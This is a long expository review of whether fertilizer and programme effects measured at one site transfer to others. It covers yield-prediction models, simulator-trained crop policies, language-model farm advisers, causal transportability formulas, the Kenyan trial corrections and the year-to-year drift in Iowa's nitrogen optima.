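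A simple correction helped more than any change to the model. It uses the average for a group of similar fields, a kind of partial pooling, and then shifts each recommendation by a fixed amount. With the settings chosen at Broadbalk, it reduced the median loss at Woburn to 0.042 tonnes. The gain disappeared when Wang and Yang assigned the curves to the wrong groups, so the groups seem to contain real information about the fields.

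This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single transfer between two English experiments. The gain was worth about £6 a hectare with wheat at £200 a tonne. Wang and Yang did not compare the corrected advice with RB209 at Woburn, and they estimated each yield curve from only three nitrogen rates, which left the best rate uncertain by about 23 kilograms. *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (2026), which uses the same two experiments, reports that the model's yield errors varied more at high nitrogen rates. Those errors matter for advice because the most profitable rates are in that range.

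### Crop policies learned in simulators

Some researchers skip yield prediction and train a program to choose the actions directly. In *reinforcement learning*, the program tries many sequences of actions and learns to repeat those that bring a higher reward. This takes thousands of seasons, so researchers train the program in a crop simulator.

In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to decide every few simulated days whether to fertilize or irrigate. They trained it in one of three simulators (DSSAT, WOFOST and Cycles) and tested it on maize in all three. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the result of doing nothing and 1 is the result of following a fixed schedule based on standard farm guidance.

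| Simulator used for the test | Model with no crop training | Model trained in another simulator | Model trained in the same simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSSAT | 0.00 | 0.31 and 0.45 | 0.94 |
| WOFOST | 2.33 | 1.94 and 2.13 | 2.99 |
| Cycles | 0.98 | 0.85 and 0.89 | 1.08 |

When tested in WOFOST and Cycles, models trained in a different simulator scored lower than the untrained model. The gain in DSSAT is partly an artefact, because the untrained model scored zero there only because it wrote its answers in the wrong format. The simulators differ in their weather, available actions and crop responses, so these scores cannot show which difference caused the losses.

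New weather was less of a problem. Within WOFOST, training on normal seasons still improved the models' results in droughts and in unusually wet, hot or cold seasons. Gui and colleagues also found that renaming the measurements had little effect. But when they withheld the four measurements of soil water and nutrients, the score fell from at least 4.4 to 0.94. A policy used on a farm without soil sensors could lack the same measurements.

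The language model also did much better than a conventional neural network trained on the same number of simulated seasons, but that may have been too few seasons for the network. On one set of tests, the network did worse than doing nothing, even with crops it had trained on.

In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) took a conventional policy trained to manage simulated wheat with South Dakota's weather from 2000 and tested it at a simulated site in southern Belgium, with weather from 1984 and a different soil. A team of language-model agents with no crop training did about as well as this policy in South Dakota and substantially better in Belgium, with much less fertilizer and water. The comparison favours the agents, because a policy trained on one year's weather in one place has had little chance to learn anything general. One season at each location is also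 not enough to separate the effect of the move from luck.

Neither group tested its policies on a real farm, and Gui and colleagues warn against using theirs to schedule fertilizer or planting without local review and field trials. Real crops respond differently from simulated ones, and the losses between simulators suggest that this difference could also cause substantial losses. *WOFOSTGym* (2025), which describes the simulator both groups used, mentions a proposal to address this difference by having a new policy imitate one already trained in simulation. Imitation alone would copy any errors the first policy learned from the simulator.

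### What language-model advisers know about a field

Farmers can already ask a language model for advice by phone. *Guided Agriculture* (Swanson, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accurate advice, which is likely to be correct, from relevant advice, which suits the farmer's language, finances and access to supplies. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, imagines a case where the advice is accurate but not relevant. A Kenyan farmer describes her problem in Kikuyu and sends a photo of her maize, and the app correctly identifies fall armyworm but recommends a spray she cannot afford.

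Such an adviser works from what the farmer tells or shows it and what it can look up about the area. A photo may show a pest, but not how much grain another 50 kilograms of nitrogen would add. Unless someone supplies a soil test or past harvests, the adviser has less information about how the field will respond than many of the formulas that failed in the Corn Belt trials had.

General models may also give advice meant for somewhere else. Fanuel, Marshall and colleagues (2025) warn in *AgriRegion* that an answer can be scientifically sound in one region and disastrous in another, so their system draws only on documents from local farm advisory services. This should prevent some serious mistakes, but those documents mostly contain advice for the region as a whole. A farmer who asks about fertilizer may still get the blanket recommendation.

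Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, found that unmodified models gave generic advice and unsupported recommendations. They trained models further on material that experts had selected, then tested them on questions from Bihar, India, by checking each fact in an answer against the experts' own. The additional training substantially increased the share of expected facts that the answers included. A smaller model trained this way matched or outperformed the most advanced general models at a fraction of the cost. But an answer that contained every expected fact could still recommend the wrong dose for a particular field.

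*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and Ofori, 2026) assessed a crop-protection adviser in Ghana on safety, helpfulness, speed and the amount of work it left for human experts. It also surveyed 30 advisory officers and 36 farmers. Their answers can show whether people find the system useful, but only harvests can show whether its advice was right. The tests in Bihar and Ghana used different questions and measures, so comparing them cannot show how much accuracy an adviser loses between regions.

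There is even less evidence on language. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports limited knowledge of how these models perform in languages with little digital text. Many test sets in those languages contain errors, and some languages lack a standard script, which makes answers harder to score. The same source estimates that a model needs 10,000 to 20,000 question-and-answer pairs to reach a baseline quality for the main crops and languages. Those pairs would teach the model what experts usually advise, but someone would still have to measure how the farmer's own field responds.

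## When can an effect measured at one site be applied at another?

Researchers can apply an effect measured at one site to another if the sites differ only in features measured at both, and if the trials covered every kind of case at the new site. The average effect can still differ between them. For example, fertilizer may work well on one soil and poorly on another, and the new site may have more of the second. A soil survey is then enough to correct the average, though it cannot correct for differences that nobody measured.

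Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, stated this condition mathematically. They call an effect *transportable* if researchers can calculate it for a new population by combining experiments done elsewhere with ordinary observations of the new population. They complained that earlier work listed what might go wrong with a transfer but rarely stated the assumptions that would make one valid.

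### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

A *selection diagram* shows what causes what, and marks the places where two sites may differ. A simple one for fertilizer is

S → soil type → yield ← fertilizer.

Each arrow in the diagram represents a direct cause, and S stands for whatever makes the sites different. The arrow from S to soil type means the sites may have different mixes of soils, which is a covariate shift. There is no arrow from S to yield, which means a given soil responds to fertilizer in the same way at both sites. The rest of the analysis depends on that arrow being absent, because if it belongs in the diagram, there may be a response shift.

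An S pointing to fertilizer would not prevent the original trial's result from being applied at the new site. Farmers there may buy less fertilizer, but the researchers in the trial decided which plots received it, so buying habits did not affect the result.

Under this diagram, the *transport formula* gives the result of fertilizing every field at the new site:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z).

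| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P*(y \| do(x)) | The probability of yield y at the new site if every field receives fertilizer amount x |
| P(y \| do(x), z) | The probability of that yield on soil type z in the original trial |
| P*(z) | The share of the new site's fields that have soil type z |
| Σz | Add up the results for all soil types |

The asterisk marks the new site, and do(x) means that someone sets the amount to x, as in a trial. Farmers who chose that amount themselves may also have better land, so their results could differ from those of a trial.

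An adviser can work out the average gain at a new site the same way, without a trial there, by multiplying the gain on each soil by that soil's share of the site and adding the results. Suppose fertilizer adds 1.2 tonnes a hectare on responsive soil and 0.2 on unresponsive soil. At a site with 80% responsive soil, the average gain is 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.0 tonne a hectare. At a site with 30%, it is 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.5 tonnes. If fertilizing a hectare costs the same as 0.4 tonnes of grain, the net gain from fertilizing every field is worth 0.6 tonnes a hectare at the first site but only 0.1 at the second.

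### Two ways to break the formula

Now suppose that half of the responsive fields at the second site lack sulphur, which nobody has tested for. The fertilizer contains no sulphur, so these fields gain only 0.2 tonnes. The average gain on responsive soil falls to 0.7 tonnes, and the average for the whole site is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35. The formula still gives 0.5, so an adviser using it would expect a profit of 0.1 tonnes a hectare, but farmers who fertilized every field would lose 0.05.

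The deficiency causes this error only because it is more common at one site than at the other. If half of the responsive fields in the original trial had also lacked sulphur, the trial would have measured a gain of 0.7 tonnes on responsive soil, and the prediction would have been right. Testing for sulphur would reveal the problem. But if the original trial included no deficient fields, the adviser would still need a trial elsewhere to learn how such fields respond.

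The formula fails in a different way when the new site has conditions that the trials never covered. Suppose sulphur is plentiful, but a quarter of the fields have acid soil, which was absent from the trials. The other three-quarters have the same 30/70 mix as before and contribute 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 tonnes to the average gain. The trials provide no estimate of the gain on acid soil. If the gain there is anywhere from 0 to 1.2 tonnes, the site's average gain is between 0.375 and 0.675 tonnes. Fertilizer costs the equivalent of 0.4 tonnes, so the adviser cannot tell whether fertilizing every field would pay.

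A computer program can easily hide this gap by dropping the acid fields and rescaling the other shares to 100%. The result is 0.5 again, which assumes that acid soil responds like the average of the other soils. It is better to find a trial on acid soil elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim describe later work on combining several trial sites, which can sometimes make a transfer possible when no single site is enough.

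Yields in trials can be much higher than on the farms where the results might be applied. American trials showed a benefit from maize hybrids that use male sterility, meaning that some plants produce no pollen. *Incorporating male sterility increases hybrid maize yield* reports that yields in those trials were 6.3 to 8.1 tonnes a hectare, three to four times what farmers in sub-Saharan Africa typically harvest. Researchers had to test the hybrids in low-input African farming to find out that they yielded more there too.

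The choice of which features to adjust for also matters. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to apply the result in New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only relevant difference, they can weight the effect at each age by New York's age mix. But suppose they don't know how the cities differ in age and have recorded only language proficiency, which varies with age but doesn't influence the outcome. New Yorkers might be more proficient because they are older, and then the average effect needs adjusting. Or they might be the same age but have learned the language earlier, and then adjusting the effect would introduce an error. The proficiency data could be identical in both cases.

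Soil colour can also mislead an adviser. Dark soil may be rich in organic matter in the region where researchers developed a program, but get its colour from clay minerals in another. Reweighting the first region's results by soil colour would then appear to adjust the prediction to local conditions without making it more accurate.

For complicated diagrams, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), by the same two researchers, gives a procedure for deciding whether a transfer is possible. The answer depends on the diagram being right, so someone who knows the sites must decide where the S arrows go. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that this takes more knowledge than drawing a causal diagram for one site. An adviser can't just add an S to every variable to be safe, because then no effect could be transferred.

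### From trial plots to ordinary farms

A trial plot and the field next to it can differ as much as two regions, because the people running a trial change how the crop is grown. In *Reconciling yield gains in agronomic trials with returns under African smallholder conditions*, Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2020) measured these differences over three seasons of trials with 336 farmers in 48 villages in Siaya County, western Kenya. The trials compared unfertilized plots with plots that received the package agronomists considered best. The package was a fertilizer blend and compost for maize, and a phosphorus fertilizer and bacteria that help the plant obtain nitrogen from the air for soybean. More than half of the soils were acidic, so the fertilizers also contained lime.

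Laajaj and colleagues recruited half of the farmers in a way that is common for such trials, by asking villagers at a meeting to nominate good farmers who would be interested. They chose the other half at random from a list of all households in each village. They also recorded how the farmers managed their other fields.

They then estimated how the gain from each package varied with weeds, soil and the farmer's characteristics, and predicted the gain for typical farmers on their own fields. Like the transport formula, this method keeps the relationship found in the trials and changes the mix of conditions. The table shows the value of the extra crop for each dollar spent on the package.

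| Calculation | Maize | Soybean |
|---|---|---|
| Agronomists' usual method | 3.9 | 12.5 |
| Counting missing plants and failed plots | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Also adjusting for care, plots and farmers | 4.2 | 0.6 |

After the correction, the estimated return on a dollar spent on the soybean package fell from $12.50 to less than $1. The gain in soybean yield was not significantly different from zero, while the maize gain hardly changed.

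About half of the soybean's apparent return came from the way agronomists calculate yield. When seeds fail to germinate or animals eat part of a crop, agronomists sometimes scale the harvest up to what a full stand of plants would have produced, and leave out plots that failed completely. This is reasonable for measuring what a fertilizer can do, but it overstates what a farmer can sell. A third of the soybean plants were missing, compared with 15% of the maize.

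For maize, the same method had hidden a benefit of fertilizer. Fertilized plots kept 91% of their plants and unfertilized plots only 79%, perhaps because fertilizer reduced damage from Striga, a parasitic weed. Scaling both yields up to a full stand therefore raised the unfertilized yields by a larger percentage. When Laajaj and colleagues stopped scaling, the calculated maize yields fell, but the difference between the plots stayed about the same.

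Farmers also took better care of the trial plots than of their other fields. An agronomist led the planting and fertilizing, and a local contact visited every week to check that the farmers were doing their share of the work. The trial plots had fewer weeds and better-prepared soil. Since weeds compete with crops for the added nutrients, this care made the packages look more effective. Correcting for it lowered the gain for both crops.

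Farmers tended to offer plots that were closer to home, of lower quality and more infested with Striga than their other land. The maize package worked less well on these plots than it would have elsewhere on the same farms, while the soybean package worked better. The farmers nominated as "good farmers" differed from the others in skills and wealth, but adjusting for this made little further difference, possibly because the researchers controlled so much of the work.

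The soybean gain collapsed because the corrections for missing plants, care and plots all lowered it. The maize gain stayed high partly because better results on ordinary plots made up for poorer care. Errors might not cancel out in another trial, so the maize result is weak evidence that agronomists can usually trust their trial figures. A standard discount is also unreliable, because the corrections affected the two crops so differently. Agronomists often assume that farmers will get 5 to 30% less than the potential yield, or require a return of at least two dollars for each dollar spent, which the original soybean figure would have easily met.

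These corrected gains are predictions, not measurements from ordinary fields. The models explained only 23 to 35% of the variation in gains, and Laajaj and colleagues had no soil tests from the farmers' other plots. A gain that is not significantly different from zero may still be real, and the package was profitable for an estimated 47% of farmers. None of the figures include the cost of labour, which would lower the returns for both crops.

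Fertilizer may also change how farmers behave. A farmer who has just paid for it may weed more carefully to protect the investment. Pearl and Bareinboim show that when a treatment affects a feature in this way, the correct weights are P*(z | do(x)), the mix of conditions at the new site after people there receive the treatment. A survey of how farmers weed today does not measure that mix. Laajaj and colleagues assumed that farmers would look after a newly fertilized field as well as they looked after the best-managed of their other fields. If farmers would take better care of it than that, the correction for care is too large.

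Trials over several seasons can also lose the farmers who did badly. Of the maize growers, 67% missed at least one season, as did 59% of the soybean growers, and on average they had gained less than those who stayed. Counting only the farmers who completed all three seasons would have overstated the gain by 28% for maize and 64% for soybean. Laajaj and colleagues avoided this by estimating the missing harvests.

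### Do multi-site trials predict local effects?

The transport formula would be most useful if measured features accounted for most of the differences between sites. Researchers can test this directly with social programmes, because they have run the same experiment in many places. *Is it who you are or where you are?* (Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2021) used data on 69,399 American welfare applicants and recipients at 59 sites. Between 1988 and 1994, researchers had randomly assigned these people either to attend a job-training programme or to be barred from it.

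The data included 23 facts about each person, such as past earnings, number of children and whether they had finished high school. Lu and colleagues reweighted the people at each site so that all 59 sites had nearly the same mix. If the sites had differed only in these features, the effects of training should have become nearly equal. But the reweighting explained only about 10% of the variation between sites. The rest may come from local conditions, such as the job market or how each office ran the programme, or from unrecorded personal differences.

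Besides knowing why past sites differed, a school head or farm adviser needs to know what will happen at their own site, and whether a statistical model can predict this better than the average of all the other sites. In 2019, Larry Orr and colleagues published a method for estimating the error in such predictions. Olsen, Orr and colleagues (2023) then tested whether richer data and better models would improve the predictions, in *Using a Multi-Site RCT to Predict Impacts for a Single Site*.

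Researchers used six randomized trials of programmes for young people, including charter schools, mentoring and gang prevention. For each site, they predicted the programme's effect from the results at the other sites, then compared the prediction with the effect measured there. The effect measured at a single site is noisy, so they used a meta-analysis across sites to separate this noise from real prediction errors.

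The simplest prediction was the average effect at the other sites. The two alternatives were lasso, a regression that drops weak predictors, and Bayesian Additive Regression Trees (BART), which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Both models could use student and school characteristics, how each site had run the programme, and what the students in the control group received instead.

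All three methods predicted well when the programme had nearly the same effect everywhere, as it did in the gang-prevention and mentoring trials. In that case the simple average is enough. When effects varied substantially, as they did for charter schools and teacher-training programmes, none was accurate. BART with all the data usually had the smallest errors, and lasso sometimes did worse than the simple average.

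The typical errors were larger than the average benefit of educational programmes on broad tests, which is 0.04 standard deviations according to a recent review. Errors that large can lead someone to mistake an average programme for a useless one, or the reverse. So a model can predict better than the pooled average and still be too inaccurate to guide a local decision.

One likely reason is that these models learn about sites from very few examples. A trial with thousands of pupils in 30 schools provides only 30 examples of how schools differ. Farm trials can cover more sites, but maps still predicted almost none of the differences in how African cereal fields responded to fertilizer.

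### Learning from untreated fields

New sites often have records of outcomes without the treatment, which these models did not use. *Transfer Estimates for Causal Effects across Heterogeneous Sites* (Menzel, 2023) uses such records to predict the effect of a programme before it begins. It applies the method to cash payments that families receive if their children attend school, with data from 640 sites in Mexico, Morocco, Indonesia, Kenya and Ecuador.

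Where the nearest secondary school is hard to reach, older children probably already attend less often, and a cash payment changes their attendance less. A survey of current attendance by age may therefore indicate how hard the school is to reach, even if nobody measured that directly. Menzel's method starts with the average effect for each kind of child across the trial sites. It then adjusts this effect using a few summaries of the new site's attendance pattern, chosen because they best predict how effects differ between sites. Two summaries worked best in this application.

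A farm version might use a site's unfertilized yield to predict its gain from fertilizer. Suppose that in earlier trials the average gain was 1.0 tonne, and the gain was 0.3 tonnes lower for each extra tonne a site yielded without fertilizer. A new site with an unfertilized yield one tonne above average would then have a predicted gain of 0.7 tonnes. Unlike the transport formula, this method can correct for some response shifts, because it allows the same soil type to respond differently at different sites.

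The method treats the new site as if it were drawn at random from the same group as the trial sites. Menzel doesn't expect this to be exactly true, since organizations often choose trial sites for a reason. He recommends discarding sites known to differ systematically from the new one and treating the prediction as a summary of the available evidence. The method also requires the kinds of people at the sites to overlap, and its adjustment is linear.

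The most important limit is that a difference between sites must show up in the untreated outcomes, and the sulphur deficiency might not. If a lack of nitrogen holds back the crop on unfertilized fields, two sites can have identical yields without fertilizer even though only one lacks sulphur. The lack of sulphur will matter only once someone adds nitrogen.

Bateni, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Treatment Effect Transportability across Heterogeneous Sites*, also start from untreated cases, but they try to predict the whole range of outcomes under treatment. That range matters to a farmer who has borrowed money for fertilizer, because an average gain of half a tonne does not show how often yields would be too low to repay the loan.

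One method compares untreated cases at the two sites to learn a transformation from the original site's outcomes to the new site's, then applies it to the treated cases from the original site. Suppose unfertilized fields yield 1, 2 and 3 tonnes at the original site, and matching fields yield 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4 tonnes at the new one. The transformation multiplies each yield by 0.8, so the method predicts that a fertilized field that yielded 2.5 tonnes at the original site would yield 2 tonnes at the new one.

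To match the fields, the method needs some features that mean the same thing at both sites, which Bateni and colleagues call *anchors*. A patient's age is a good anchor, but a risk score that only one hospital uses is not. The method allows other measurements to differ in scale or definition, which would make ordinary reweighting fail. In simulations and in data on human tumours grown in laboratory animals, the method recovered the range of treated outcomes better than competing approaches.

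The method works only if the difference between the sites affects treated and untreated cases in the same way. Better nursing for every patient at one hospital would meet this condition, but a different dose of the drug being studied would not. Nobody can check this with the available data, because the new site has no treated cases. In the sulphur example, the method would fail for the same reason as Menzel's.

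The method also requires treated outcomes to fall within the range of untreated ones, because it can learn the transformation only where there are untreated cases. In the example, unfertilized fields yield 1 to 3 tonnes, so a fertilized field that yields 5 tonnes is far outside the range. A more effective fertilizer is likely to push more fields outside it.

### Policies that tolerate a shift

An adviser who cannot predict the effect at a new site can look for a policy that would do tolerably well across many possible sites. In *Externally Valid Policy Choice*, Adjaho and Christensen (2022) consider every population that differs from the trial population by no more than a chosen amount. They score each policy by its worst result across these populations and choose the one with the best score.

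One method measures the distance between two populations by how far people's characteristics and outcomes would have to move to turn one population into the other. The limit on this distance, ε (epsilon), is also the largest change in the average treatment effect that the analysis allows for, so a policymaker can set it by judging how much the average effect might plausibly change. Unlike some other measures of distance, this one can include populations with characteristics that were absent from the trial, such as acid soil.

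In one application, business training had raised profits at women-led firms in rural Kenya by 157 shillings after one year. Average profits at untrained firms changed by about 13 shillings a year, so Adjaho and Christensen suggest an ε of about 50 for a decision made four years after the experiment. This is a sensible starting point, but it assumes that the effect of training changes no faster than profits at untrained firms. In the sulphur example, unfertilized yields might not differ between the sites, which would suggest an ε of zero, even though the gain from fertilizer was 0.15 tonnes lower than predicted.

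Suppose that only outcomes can shift, that they can fall without limit, and that characteristics such as soil type stay the same. The worst case then lowers every policy's score by ε. At the site with 80% responsive soil, fertilizing only the responsive fields earns 0.8 × (1.2 − 0.4) = 0.64 tonnes a hectare after costs, compared with 0.60 for fertilizing everything. With an ε of 0.3, the scores fall to 0.34 and 0.30, so fertilizing only the responsive fields still scores higher.

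Each policy is scored against its own worst case, so tailoring can still do worse than fertilizing everything at some sites within that distance. If unresponsive soil gained 0.6 tonnes at the new site instead of 0.2, fertilizing everything would earn 0.68 and tailoring 0.64. The adviser could also do nothing. If the adviser measures each policy by its gain over doing nothing, that option always scores zero and becomes the best choice once ε is greater than 0.64.

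The results change when characteristics can shift too. Unlike a policy of treating everyone, a tailored policy draws a line between those who get the treatment and those who don't, and in the worst case people end up on the wrong side of it. This does the most damage when the treatment has large effects in opposite directions on people close to the line.

Adjaho and Christensen illustrate this with two invented populations. Treating everyone has an average benefit of 0.25 in both, and if nothing shifts, the best tailored policy has the same benefit in one population as in the other. In the first population, the tailored policy still beats treating everyone or no one at an ε of 0.5. In the second, where the large effects lie near the line, treating everyone becomes the best policy once ε exceeds about 0.36.

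A faulty soil test can have the same effect on a farm policy. Suppose half of the fields have a soil pH just above a threshold and gain 1 tonne a hectare from fertilizer after costs, while the other half are just below it and lose 0.5 tonnes. Fertilizing only the fields above the threshold gains an average of 0.5 tonnes a hectare, and a blanket policy of fertilizing every field gains 0.25. If the new region's laboratory misclassifies more than a third of each group, the blanket policy gains more.

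Tailoring is even riskier when fields that look the same respond differently. Two policies may have equal average results in a trial, but the one that gives the same advice to such varied fields can lose more in the worst case, because a shift could move the fields that benefit most out of the treated group and those that lose most into it. Paired trials on African farms found this kind of variation between neighbours. A threshold is safer where the fields near it have little to gain or lose from fertilizer, because the farmer then loses little if a field is put on the wrong side.

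## How quickly does good advice go out of date?

Advice can become wrong even at the site it was written for, because conditions there change. Weather and prices swing from year to year, while other changes, such as higher-yielding corn, build up over decades. In Iowa, the average optimum nitrogen rate fell by 55 pounds an acre between 2024 and 2025. At the best available estimate of long-term drift in the Midwest, a change that large would take 23 years.

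### How returns vary with rain and prices

Most field studies measure an effect in one season. *External Validity in a Stochastic World* (Rosenzweig and Udry, 2020) examines how far such a result can be from the long-run average. It estimates the return on what farmers spend at planting, including labour and fertilizer, in each of several years.

The study followed 1,352 households in 75 communities in northern Ghana for three years. An earlier trial had randomly given some of these households cash or rainfall insurance, which led them to invest more. For India, the study used records from four villages in Maharashtra from 2005 to 2011. The official monsoon forecast took the place of the trial there, because a good forecast leads farmers to spend more but does not itself affect the crop.

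Rosenzweig and Udry divided the Ghanaian communities into 11 clusters. In one cluster, which they call typical, the estimated return was 54% in the first year, −192% in the second and 248% in the third. A loss larger than the sum invested suggests that the estimates are quite noisy. With partial pooling, the estimated returns were still 32%, −112% and 146%.

Returns varied more from year to year than from place to place. Within a cluster, the standard deviation of returns over time was about 121 percentage points, while the standard deviation of three-year averages across clusters was 58. Independent yearly variation of 121 points would alone give those averages a standard deviation of about 70, so these data give no evidence that some clusters had lastingly better returns.

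Rosenzweig and Udry then combined the estimated effect of rain with long rainfall records. The chance that a one-year study would come within 10 percentage points of the long-run expected return was 1 to 2%. In both countries, the chance rose to 4% for within 30 points and 6% for within 50. In India, the return in a year of average rain was about 660%, so an error of 50 points is relatively small and the Indian figures are less alarming than they look.

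They give no single figure for how much wider a one-year study's confidence interval should be, but one can be calculated for each country from their results. For India, a 6% chance of coming within 50 points implies that rain alone gives the return a standard deviation of about 660 points. Combining that with the ordinary standard error of 290 makes the interval about 2.5 times as wide. For Ghana, the same calculation makes it about nine times as wide.

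The Ghanaian figure is probably too high for ordinary use. It depends on an imprecise estimate of how returns respond to rain, and the returns Rosenzweig and Udry measured directly varied much less. After they removed sampling error, the standard deviation across clusters and years was about 150 points. With that figure, the interval would be 2.3 times as wide, and the chance of coming within 50 points would be about a quarter. The three study years may also have had steadier rain than the 65-year record. All these ratios are rough because a one-year study would start with a larger standard error.

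Crop prices add to the uncertainty. Within a seven-year span, with rainfall held constant, the return was 50 to 70% higher in the year with the highest crop prices than in the year with the lowest.

A researcher with only one season of data might try to learn the effect of weather by comparing wet villages with dry ones. When Rosenzweig and Udry used this method to predict returns in later years, the correlations with actual returns were −0.20, 0.38 and 0.44. Wetter areas also tended to be wealthier, so the comparison mixes the effects of rain and wealth. But estimates from following the same farmers for two years predicted returns in the third year no better, with a correlation of 0.39. With only 11 clusters, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero.

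An easier precaution is to check how typical the study year was. Rosenzweig and Udry did this for Esther Duflo's estimate that each year of schooling in Indonesia raised earnings by about 7%. Oil prices affect the pay of educated workers there, and her data came from 1995, when the price was close to its average for the decade. Data from 2000, when oil was expensive, would have made the estimate about 1.5 percentage points too high. An agronomist can similarly compare a trial season's rainfall with the local weather station's records.

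### Iowa's yearly swings

The Iowa Nitrogen Initiative, a partnership led by Iowa State University, has run more than 1,200 nitrogen trials on private farms since 2022. The farmers' own machinery varies the nitrogen rate across the field, which makes a trial about 90% cheaper than one on a research farm, according to one of the initiative's leaflets. Farmers apply their usual type of fertilizer at their usual time. The table shows the averages from Iowa Corn's *Iowa Nitrogen Initiative Year in Review for 2025* (2026).

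| Year | Economic optimum (lb/acre) | Yield (bu/acre) | Nitrogen per bushel (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 196 ± 35 | 228 ± 30 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 226 ± 40 | 243 ± 33 | 0.94 |
| 2025 | 171 ± 40 | 228 ± 27 | 0.75 |

Yields were the same in 2023 and 2025, but the crop needed 25 pounds less fertilizer in 2025. Iowa Corn suggests that warm, wet mid-season weather sped up the release of nitrogen from organic matter in the soil. Many farmers could not have adjusted for that weather, because 57% of that year's trials received their nitrogen before planting, most of them in the previous fall.

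Iowa Corn does not define the ± figures, but they are probably standard deviations. They must describe the spread between trials rather than the uncertainty of the mean. Slides published by the Iowa Farm Bureau list 270 trials in 2023, and if 35 pounds were the standard error of their mean, the individual optima would have a standard deviation of about 575 pounds, which is absurd. The slides also show one producer whose fields had optima from 171 to 331 pounds that year, with a standard deviation of 18% of their mean, the same percentage as the statewide figure (35 out of 196).

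With this many trials, chance cannot explain the changes in the yearly means. A different mix of fields might explain part of them. The Initiative has been recruiting fields that receive manure and so need less fertilizer, and these made up 18% of the 2025 trials. If they needed 100 pounds less than other fields and the 2024 trials had included none, they would account for 18 of the 55 pounds.

The differences between fields in the same year are even larger. With each year weighted equally, the yearly means account for about a quarter of the total variation in optima. The rest comes from differences between trials within a year, whether lasting or due to local weather.

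In 493 of the Initiative's trials analysed on the blog The Manure Scoop (2026), region, year, previous crop and yield together likewise left about 75% of the variation unexplained. An adviser would do worse before the season, when the yield and the effect of the year are still unknown.

To account for this uncertainty, the Initiative's online tool, N-FACT, gives a probability-based range of optimum rates instead of a single rate. According to Iowa State University's *Iowa Nitrogen Initiative*, the tool combines the trial results with APSIM, a computer model of crop growth. The user enters the location, crop rotation, planting date, prices and soil nitrate after the last harvest. The user also chooses a level of rainfall for the coming season, so the range depends partly on a guess about the weather.

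According to the Initiative's leaflet, using N-FACT instead of the older MRTN recommendation could save $432 million a year, or about $33 an acre across Iowa's roughly 13 million acres of corn. On the example field used earlier, a blanket rate set at the true average would lose only about $28 an acre if optima varied as much as Iowa's. Unless Iowa's yield curves bend more sharply than that field's, much of the $33 would have to come from correcting an MRTN average that is wrong for current conditions, which a new blanket rate could also do.

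### Is the optimum rising?

There is good evidence that the Midwest's average economic optimum has risen. Iowa State University's *Hayes publishes in Nature Communications* (2025) summarizes a study by Mitchell Baum and colleagues, who combined 379 long-term and 176 short-term experiments. They found that the optimum rose by 2.7 kilograms a hectare each year from 1991 to 2021, or about 1.2% a year. Over 30 years, that is 81 kilograms a hectare, or 72 pounds an acre.

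The optimum nitrogen fertilizer rate in the Corn Belt has been rising for decades, according to Roepke (2025), in *Ideal Nitrogen Fertilizer Rates in Corn Belt Have Been Climbing for Decades*. Farmers noticed the rise before researchers, who had thought the optimum fluctuated around a constant level. Baum and colleagues mainly attribute the rise to wetter springs, which wash away more nitrogen, and to larger crops, which take up more. Yields also rose by about 1.2% a year, so the optimum amount per bushel hardly changed. Baum expects the optimum rate to keep rising as long as yields do, unless farmers use nitrogen much more efficiently.

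Ohio's trials do not show the same drift. Ohio State University Extension's *Nitrogen rate to optimize corn yield* describes 431 trials between 1976 and 2021. The nitrogen rate that maximized yield did not change significantly, even though yield at that rate rose by 52%. The extension service suggests that newer hybrids use nitrogen more efficiently.

The Ohio researchers measured the rate that maximizes yield, while Baum and colleagues' main result concerns the rate that maximizes profit, but this difference probably explains little of the disagreement. Roepke reports that the gap between the two rates shrank by 79% over the 30 years, and a later study says Baum and colleagues found a gap of 3 kilograms. Even if that was the gap at the end of the period, it had shrunk by only about 11 kilograms, so the yield-maximizing rate must also have risen, by about 70 kilograms. The drift may differ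 between states, or the Ohio trials may be too variable to detect it. Either way, an adviser in Ohio should not simply add 2.7 kilograms a year to an old recommendation.

### Can farmers still cut their rates?

One study seems to point in the opposite direction. In *Environmental and societal costs of maize production decrease by addressing the uncertainty*, Palmero, Davidson and colleagues (2026) conclude that Corn Belt farmers could use 12 to 16% less nitrogen with negligible risk to yields. They used the same 49 trials, from 2014 to 2016, as the comparison of 31 nitrogen tools. For each trial, they fitted many yield curves consistent with the data and calculated the best nitrogen rate on each.

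Palmero and colleagues kept 32 trials, in which the economic optimum averaged 180 kilograms a hectare. The 95% interval around each trial's optimum was 81 kilograms wide on average. The discarded trials included some where yield kept rising up to the highest rate tested. They argue that keeping them would have exaggerated the possible cuts. But fields like these could also lose the most from a cut.

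The proposed reduction starts from the rate that maximizes yield, which Palmero and colleagues assume farmers apply. In three representative trials, lowering this to the most profitable rate saved 14 to 22 kilograms. Dropping slightly further, to a rate with a 30% chance of still being at or above the optimum, saved another 7 to 19 kilograms.

"Negligible risk" here means a probable but small loss. Across the 32 trials, the full reduction had an average 71% chance of lowering the yield, with expected losses of 64 to 158 kilograms of grain a hectare. At the prices used for the example field, that grain is worth $13 to $31, while the fertilizer saved in the three representative trials is worth $23 to $45. Palmero and colleagues estimate that less pollution would bring society a further $230 million to $530 million. They assumed that all the corn in eight states responds like one of the three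 representative trials, so the range is only rough.

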